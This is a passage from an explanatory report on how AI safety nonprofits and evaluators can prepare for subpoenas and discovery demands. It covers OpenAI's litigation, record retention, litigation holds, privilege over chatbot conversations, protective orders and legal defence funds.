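The New York Times, the publisher Ziff Davis and a group of authors are suing OpenAI in New York for training its models on their work without permission. Their lawyers learned about the journal of OpenAI's president, Brockman, from the unsealed filings in Musk's case. On 30 January 2026 they asked the court to make OpenAI search it and hand over the relevant parts. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts judging that defence consider whether the copying was commercial, and the lawyers thought Brockman's private notes about making billions would help to show that it was.

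According to the motion by Susman Godfrey (2026), one of the plaintiffs' law firms, OpenAI had never searched the journal for the copyright case. OpenAI suggested that it might not be able to collect the journal, because press reports had called it Brockman's personal diary. The plaintiffs answered that OpenAI had already produced parts of it for Musk and did not claim even to have asked Brockman. They cited an earlier case in which the court rejected a company's claim that it had no control over a former employee's personal journal, partly because the company had not asked him to cooperate.

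Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in March to hand over portions of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In May she ordered the company to produce the deposition transcripts from Musk's case. She found them relevant to OpenAI's "commercialization efforts" and thought the plaintiffs could use them to show that witnesses had changed their stories, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026). OpenAI argued that the order did not cover the exhibits the lawyers had shown the witnesses. Wang gave the company until five o'clock the next day to produce them or pay $100 a day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits* (2026).

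The plaintiffs only had to show that Brockman's journal was relevant enough to produce. A note he wrote in 2017 seems like weak evidence about why OpenAI copied newspaper articles, and it is already well known that the company makes money. The court's seal had protected him until January mainly because the other plaintiffs did not know the journal existed. The director of an AI safety nonprofit who plans her work in a personal notebook could face the same argument about relevance if someone sued the nonprofit.

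### The files of AI safety groups themselves

No leak or court disclosure in 2025 or 2026 seems to have made public the private files of an AI safety nonprofit, funder or evaluator, though a small one might have gone unnoticed. The nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in Musk's case gave it very little. The trial exhibits included a December 2024 message in which Mark Zuckerberg told Musk that Meta had written to California's attorney general in support of his lawsuit. This partly supports OpenAI's suspicion that its rivals were helping each other, but the message did not involve a nonprofit.

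Leaks have more often exposed the companies than the safety groups. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) drew on internal OpenAI Slack messages that came from inside the company, not from its critics.

Critics have accused AI safety groups of secret coordination without relying on leaked emails. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a student publication, Justin Wang (2026) alleged "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. One of his main examples is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed in July 2026. Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise it. He traced their links to effective altruism through forum accounts, LinkedIn pages, political donations and the groups'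 lists of funders.

Some of these links are thin. Wang points out that one of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. But he worked there from 2024 to 2025, after FTX had collapsed. Shared funders and old jobs show that people probably know each other, but not that they agreed on a plan, which is why a critic would value the groups' strategy emails highly. Those emails might reveal a coordinated campaign. Even if they only showed people arguing about the wording of a letter, a hostile writer could probably find a sentence that sounded bad.

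If Tomek Korbak's account is right, his messages to the evaluator METR got him fired without becoming public. In October 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and he said OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

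The researchers dispute that the policies were clear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation, and that Korbak followed them as they stood. They deny leaking to the press. They also report that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and worry that OpenAI will use the firings to give METR less access. This is evidence of a chilling effect, though it comes from people with an obvious grievance, and OpenAI has not announced that it will cut off METR's access.

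Nobody has published Korbak's messages, so outsiders can't tell whether he was careless with secrets or doing his job. METR presumably has copies, and the FTC could demand them.

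## What can a group do before a demand arrives?

A group can lawfully keep fewer files, get legal advice in a form that stays private, and arrange its contracts and money so that a demand does less damage. It has to do most of this before anyone threatens it. Deleting old emails on a fixed schedule is routine, but deleting them once a lawsuit is expected can lose the group the case, and in some circumstances it is a crime.

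### Deciding what to keep

A retention schedule sets how long a group keeps each kind of record. A small AI safety nonprofit might keep chat messages for 90 days, emails for a year, and contracts and accounts for seven years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Data Subpoenas and Online Harassment Are Silencing Many Nonprofits* advises groups to collect only the data their mission requires and delete it as soon as possible.

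A schedule also makes a demand much cheaper to answer. In the earlier example, a lawyer had to review 20,000 messages about a bill, for $120,000. If those messages had been spread evenly over five years and the group had kept only the last year's, the lawyer would have had 4,000 to review, for $24,000.

In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), a case about the shredding of documents on the energy company Enron, the Supreme Court accepted that businesses commonly adopt document retention schedules partly to keep information from others, including the government. Managers may tell staff to follow a valid schedule in ordinary circumstances.

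Groups with federal grants must generally keep the related records for three years, and professors at public universities must follow their university's retention rules. Research data should probably be exempt from any deletion schedule, since an evaluator that deleted its test results after 90 days couldn't defend them if accused of getting them wrong.

Deleting messages also doesn't remove copies held elsewhere, so a deletion schedule that leaves out back-ups and staff phones mostly makes old messages harder for the group itself to find. Musk had MacAskill's texts, and a back-up server at East Anglia probably preserved many of the emails that Phil Jones thought he had deleted.

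### When deletion has to stop

A litigation hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything that might matter to a particular case. Anyone who reasonably expects to be a party to a lawsuit has to issue a hold, even if nobody has filed the suit yet. A nonparty usually has no such duty until it receives a subpoena.

Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, even if the investigation has not begun. Once reporters had written that the FTC planned to send METR a demand, METR had good reason to suspend routine deletion of records about the incidents it had investigated, whether or not a demand ever came.

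Google's internal chat program deleted many messages after 24 hours, and employees under a litigation hold could decide for themselves which chats to save. Judge James Donato, who heard a lawsuit over Google's app store, found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve evidence. He let the jury assume that the missing messages would have hurt the company. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes him calling this remedy "reasonable and proportionate". The jury found against Google in December 2023.

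Amit Mehta, the judge in the government's case over Google's search monopoly, was more lenient. He dealt with the chats in three pages at the end of a 286-page opinion, PYMNTS reported. He imposed no penalty because a penalty would not have changed the outcome, but he warned companies against leaving employees to decide what evidence to preserve.

Many small groups have a similar problem because their staff use messaging apps with disappearing messages. Once a hold begins, someone has to make sure every employee has turned off the timer.

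### What a lawyer's involvement protects

Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to get or give legal advice and that both keep confidential. The person claiming the privilege has to prove each element. If the director of an AI safety group asks its lawyer whether it may publish a leaked document, the question and the answer are privileged. If the director emails colleagues about how to win over a senator and copies in the lawyer, the email is not privileged, because nobody is asking for legal advice.

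Unprivileged communications, including emails, are not "alchemically changed into privileged ones" when a client later shares them with a lawyer, as Rakoff (2026) wrote in *United States v. Heppner*. Marking them "privileged" doesn't make them so either, and it can backfire. According to Edelman, plaintiffs in a New York lawsuit have accused Google of a policy of mislabelling sensitive information this way to avoid discovery.

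Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover a lawyer's non-legal work, so an email from Encode's Nathan Calvin about how to pass SB 53 would not be privileged merely because he is a lawyer. A group can also lose the privilege by forwarding legal advice to an ally. Congressional committees don't consider themselves bound by the privilege, though they often respect it.

Work product is a related protection for material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on the other side's weaknesses. An opponent can sometimes get this material by showing a strong enough need. Chatbots have recently made the protection important.

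### Conversations with AI assistants

People now type things into chatbots that they might once have kept in a notebook or told only a lawyer. Racovsky (2026) reports in *ChatGPT como testigo* that The Washington Post found at least 12 cases in two years in which chatbot histories were used as evidence.

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out his defence after he received a grand jury subpoena. He later shared the results with his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents of these conversations, and Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and the conversations weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to others. The documents weren't work product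 either, because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff thought Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if they had told him to use it. He also held that Heppner gave up the privilege on anything his lawyers had told him that he typed into Claude.

Several other judges have protected such conversations. A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a magistrate judge in Detroit reached the opposite result on work product in a civil case, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) describes. In March, Dominguez Braswell (2026) did the same in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* for a man representing himself in an employment case. She reasoned that the federal rule on civil lawsuits protects what a party prepares, even without a lawyer. She also thought that a user's chats can remain private even though a company can access them, since Google has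 access to millions of people's emails.

A New York judge adopted this reasoning in June and quashed a subpoena to OpenAI in a business dispute, *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026). The subpoena sought the prompts that John Recchio, a defendant representing himself, had typed into ChatGPT. The day before that ruling, a Texas judge protected a company executive's ChatGPT conversations about his own case after reading them in private, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). A lawyer's own prompts can also be protected, as a federal court found in a 2025 copyright case against Anthropic that Dechert cites.

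These are all trial-level decisions, so other judges are free to disagree with them. They also concern people using chatbots to prepare for lawsuits, but AI safety groups mostly use chatbots for other things. If a group's policy director asks ChatGPT which senators might change their minds, the conversation is not work product under either approach. A court would probably treat it much like an email, and the group would have to argue relevance, burden or the associational privilege.

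The company storing an AI safety group's chatbot conversations may also be its opponent. Dominguez Braswell thought that using a chatbot didn't give up work-product protection, partly because an adversary was unlikely to see the material. That argument would have been much weaker for Encode if it had drafted its objection to OpenAI's subpoena in ChatGPT.

Deleting a chatbot conversation may not remove the company's copy. In May 2025 the judge in the New York copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, but OpenAI had to retain the logs it had already set aside, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

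AI transcription of meetings causes similar trouble. Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) explains an August 2026 decision in which a Delaware court compared a board's official minutes with AI-generated transcripts of the same meetings. Minutes normally record what a board decided and why, while a transcript also records jokes and changes of mind. A group that wants only minutes should check that transcription is off.

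### Separate accounts

Researchers often work for a university, advise a nonprofit and campaign as private citizens. They should use a different account for each role. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *What Scientists Should Know About Writing Open Letters* (2023) suggests that scientists who must put an email address on an open letter use a personal one, and keep the letter off their institution's website unless the institution produced it.

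Keeping separate accounts mostly helps with records requests, as with the Berkeley professor's three accounts. It helps much less against a subpoena, which can reach any account the recipient controls.

Personal accounts also cause problems for the group, because its retention schedule doesn't delete anything from them and its lawyer may have to ask every employee to search their own phone.

### Contracts with AI companies

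An evaluator that tests unreleased models usually signs a confidentiality agreement. These agreements commonly let the evaluator disclose secrets when the law requires it, provided that it discloses no more than it must and, where the law allows, tells the AI company first. The notice gives the company time to defend its secrets. Rule 45 lets a judge quash or modify a subpoena for trade secrets or confidential research to protect anyone the subpoena affects, so the company can go to court even if the evaluator can't afford to.

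Such a clause doesn't protect the evaluator's own drafts and notes unless they contain the company's secrets. The evaluator could also ask the company, in return, to pay the cost of answering demands about its models and to warn the evaluator if someone demands their correspondence from the company. That warning would have been useful to anyone who wrote to OpenAI, since Musk's lawyers obtained a great many of its files.

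### Protective orders

If a group has to produce documents in a lawsuit, it should first ask for a protective order, a court order that limits who can read the documents and what they can do with them. Lawyers often label documents "Confidential" or "Attorney's Eyes Only", and the second label normally keeps them from the opposing company's own staff. In *Unimacts Global, LLC v. Ayr Energy Inc* (2026), for example, the Texas Business Court refused to let lawyers from an Indian firm read documents with either label.

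An AI safety group facing OpenAI would benefit most from a limit that kept its emails about a bill away from the people lobbying on that bill. The group could also ask the judge to bar the company from putting the documents into an AI model. Courts have started to write limits on AI use into their orders. Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential documents into mainstream chatbots and made the plaintiff name the tool he had already used. The Texas executive won protection for his ChatGPT conversations but had to list every document from the other side that he had given the program, according to ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026).

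The most recent ruling concerned Alan Tillman, who is defending himself against a trademark lawsuit by Airbnb. He gave Codex, OpenAI's AI agent, access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying the safeguards that the protective order required. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland decided on 2 December 2026 that giving the program access was enough to break the order (Robinson 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). An AI safety group that receives confidential documents in a lawsuit could make the same mistake, especially if its staff let AI agents work across all their files.

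A protective order is not permanent secrecy. The judge can unseal documents that become important to the case, as happened with Greg Brockman's journal.

### Who helps, and what it costs

Two scientists started the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund in September 2011, when the American Tradition Institute was suing for Michael Mann's emails. They wanted to help climate scientists like him pay legal fees, Mother Jones (2011) reported. The fund raised more than $100,000 for Mann's case, according to Wikipedia's *Climate Science Legal Defense Fund*.

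The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund now spends much of its effort on preparation. Its *A Pocket Guide for Scientists* (2020) has chapters on records laws, congressional investigations and civil subpoenas, and gives a telephone number for free, confidential advice. The fund relies partly on outside lawyers who work for free. In 2023 it helped scientists with records requests, and also helped those who feared defamation claims over new research or retaliation by their employers, according to its *Impact Report 2023* (2023).

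AI safety groups don't seem to have an equivalent. The closest are three organisations that AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* lists for people inside AI companies who report wrongdoing: Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Psst.org and The Signals Network. All three offer free legal advice and some money towards hiring other lawyers. Legal fees in a retaliation case are commonly $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI. An OpenAI employee who had spoken to the Midas Project might qualify for this help, but the Midas Project itself probably would not.

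The first of the three runs the fund most specific to AI safety and was one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. It is unclear whether the fund is still active. AIWI still listed it in November 2025, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked it inactive in April 2026.

Two other programmes do related legal work but don't clearly cover AI safety researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University offers legal support to researchers who study online platforms, and several foundations agreed to set up a fund for these researchers' legal expenses, according to *Knight Institute to Provide New Legal Support to Researchers Studying Online Platforms*. A researcher who tests chatbots might persuade the institute that a chatbot is a platform. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, launched Frontier Legal Defense in June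 2026 to litigate over AI policy, but the announcement includes no offer to defend researchers.

A general fund for nonprofits might not have enough money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that one such fund, which Asian Americans/Pacific Islanders in Philanthropy helped set up, gave out $850,000 in its first round, after more than 470 applicants asked for $32.5 million.

Insurance can fill part of the gap if a group buys it early. Insurers normally ask applicants about known disputes, then exclude those disputes or refuse to sell a policy. The Midas Project was refused one after it received subpoenas. Even a policy bought in time may not cover subpoenas, because many policies cover only claims against the group, and a subpoena to a nonparty is not a claim against anyone. A group should therefore ask in writing whether the policy pays for answering subpoenas and government demands.

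### Whether this is concealment

AI safety groups ask AI companies to publish their safety practices, report their accidents and let employees speak. An AI company could fairly ask why the same groups delete their chats after 90 days and refuse to name their donors.

AI safety groups are asking companies for a different kind of disclosure than private correspondence. SB 53 covers companies' safety practices and serious incidents, not their executives' emails. A group could meet a similar standard by publishing its methods, data, corrections and funding sources while keeping its drafts and internal arguments private, as companies can.

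This answer doesn't excuse every deletion. Some watchdogs have made good use of companies' private messages, and a group that quotes Brockman's journal can't credibly argue that nobody should ever read such things. If a group kept most of its messages for years but set those about OpenAI to vanish within a day, a judge or a reporter would conclude that it was hiding something, much as Donato did about Google. Quickly deleting the names of confidential sources is easier to defend, because it protects people who could lose their jobs and the group can be open about doing it.

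Funding is the hardest part to prepare for. The Midas Project could point to its small income, but a larger group can't use its public tax filings to show who funds it, because they normally leave out donors' names. A group could name every donor who gives more than a set amount, tell those donors so before accepting their money, and keep smaller donors private. It would lose a few large donors, possibly including people at AI companies with good reasons for staying anonymous. A rival might still avoid being named by giving through an intermediary. But if a company demanded the full donor list, the group could say that the gifts large enough to influence it were already public.
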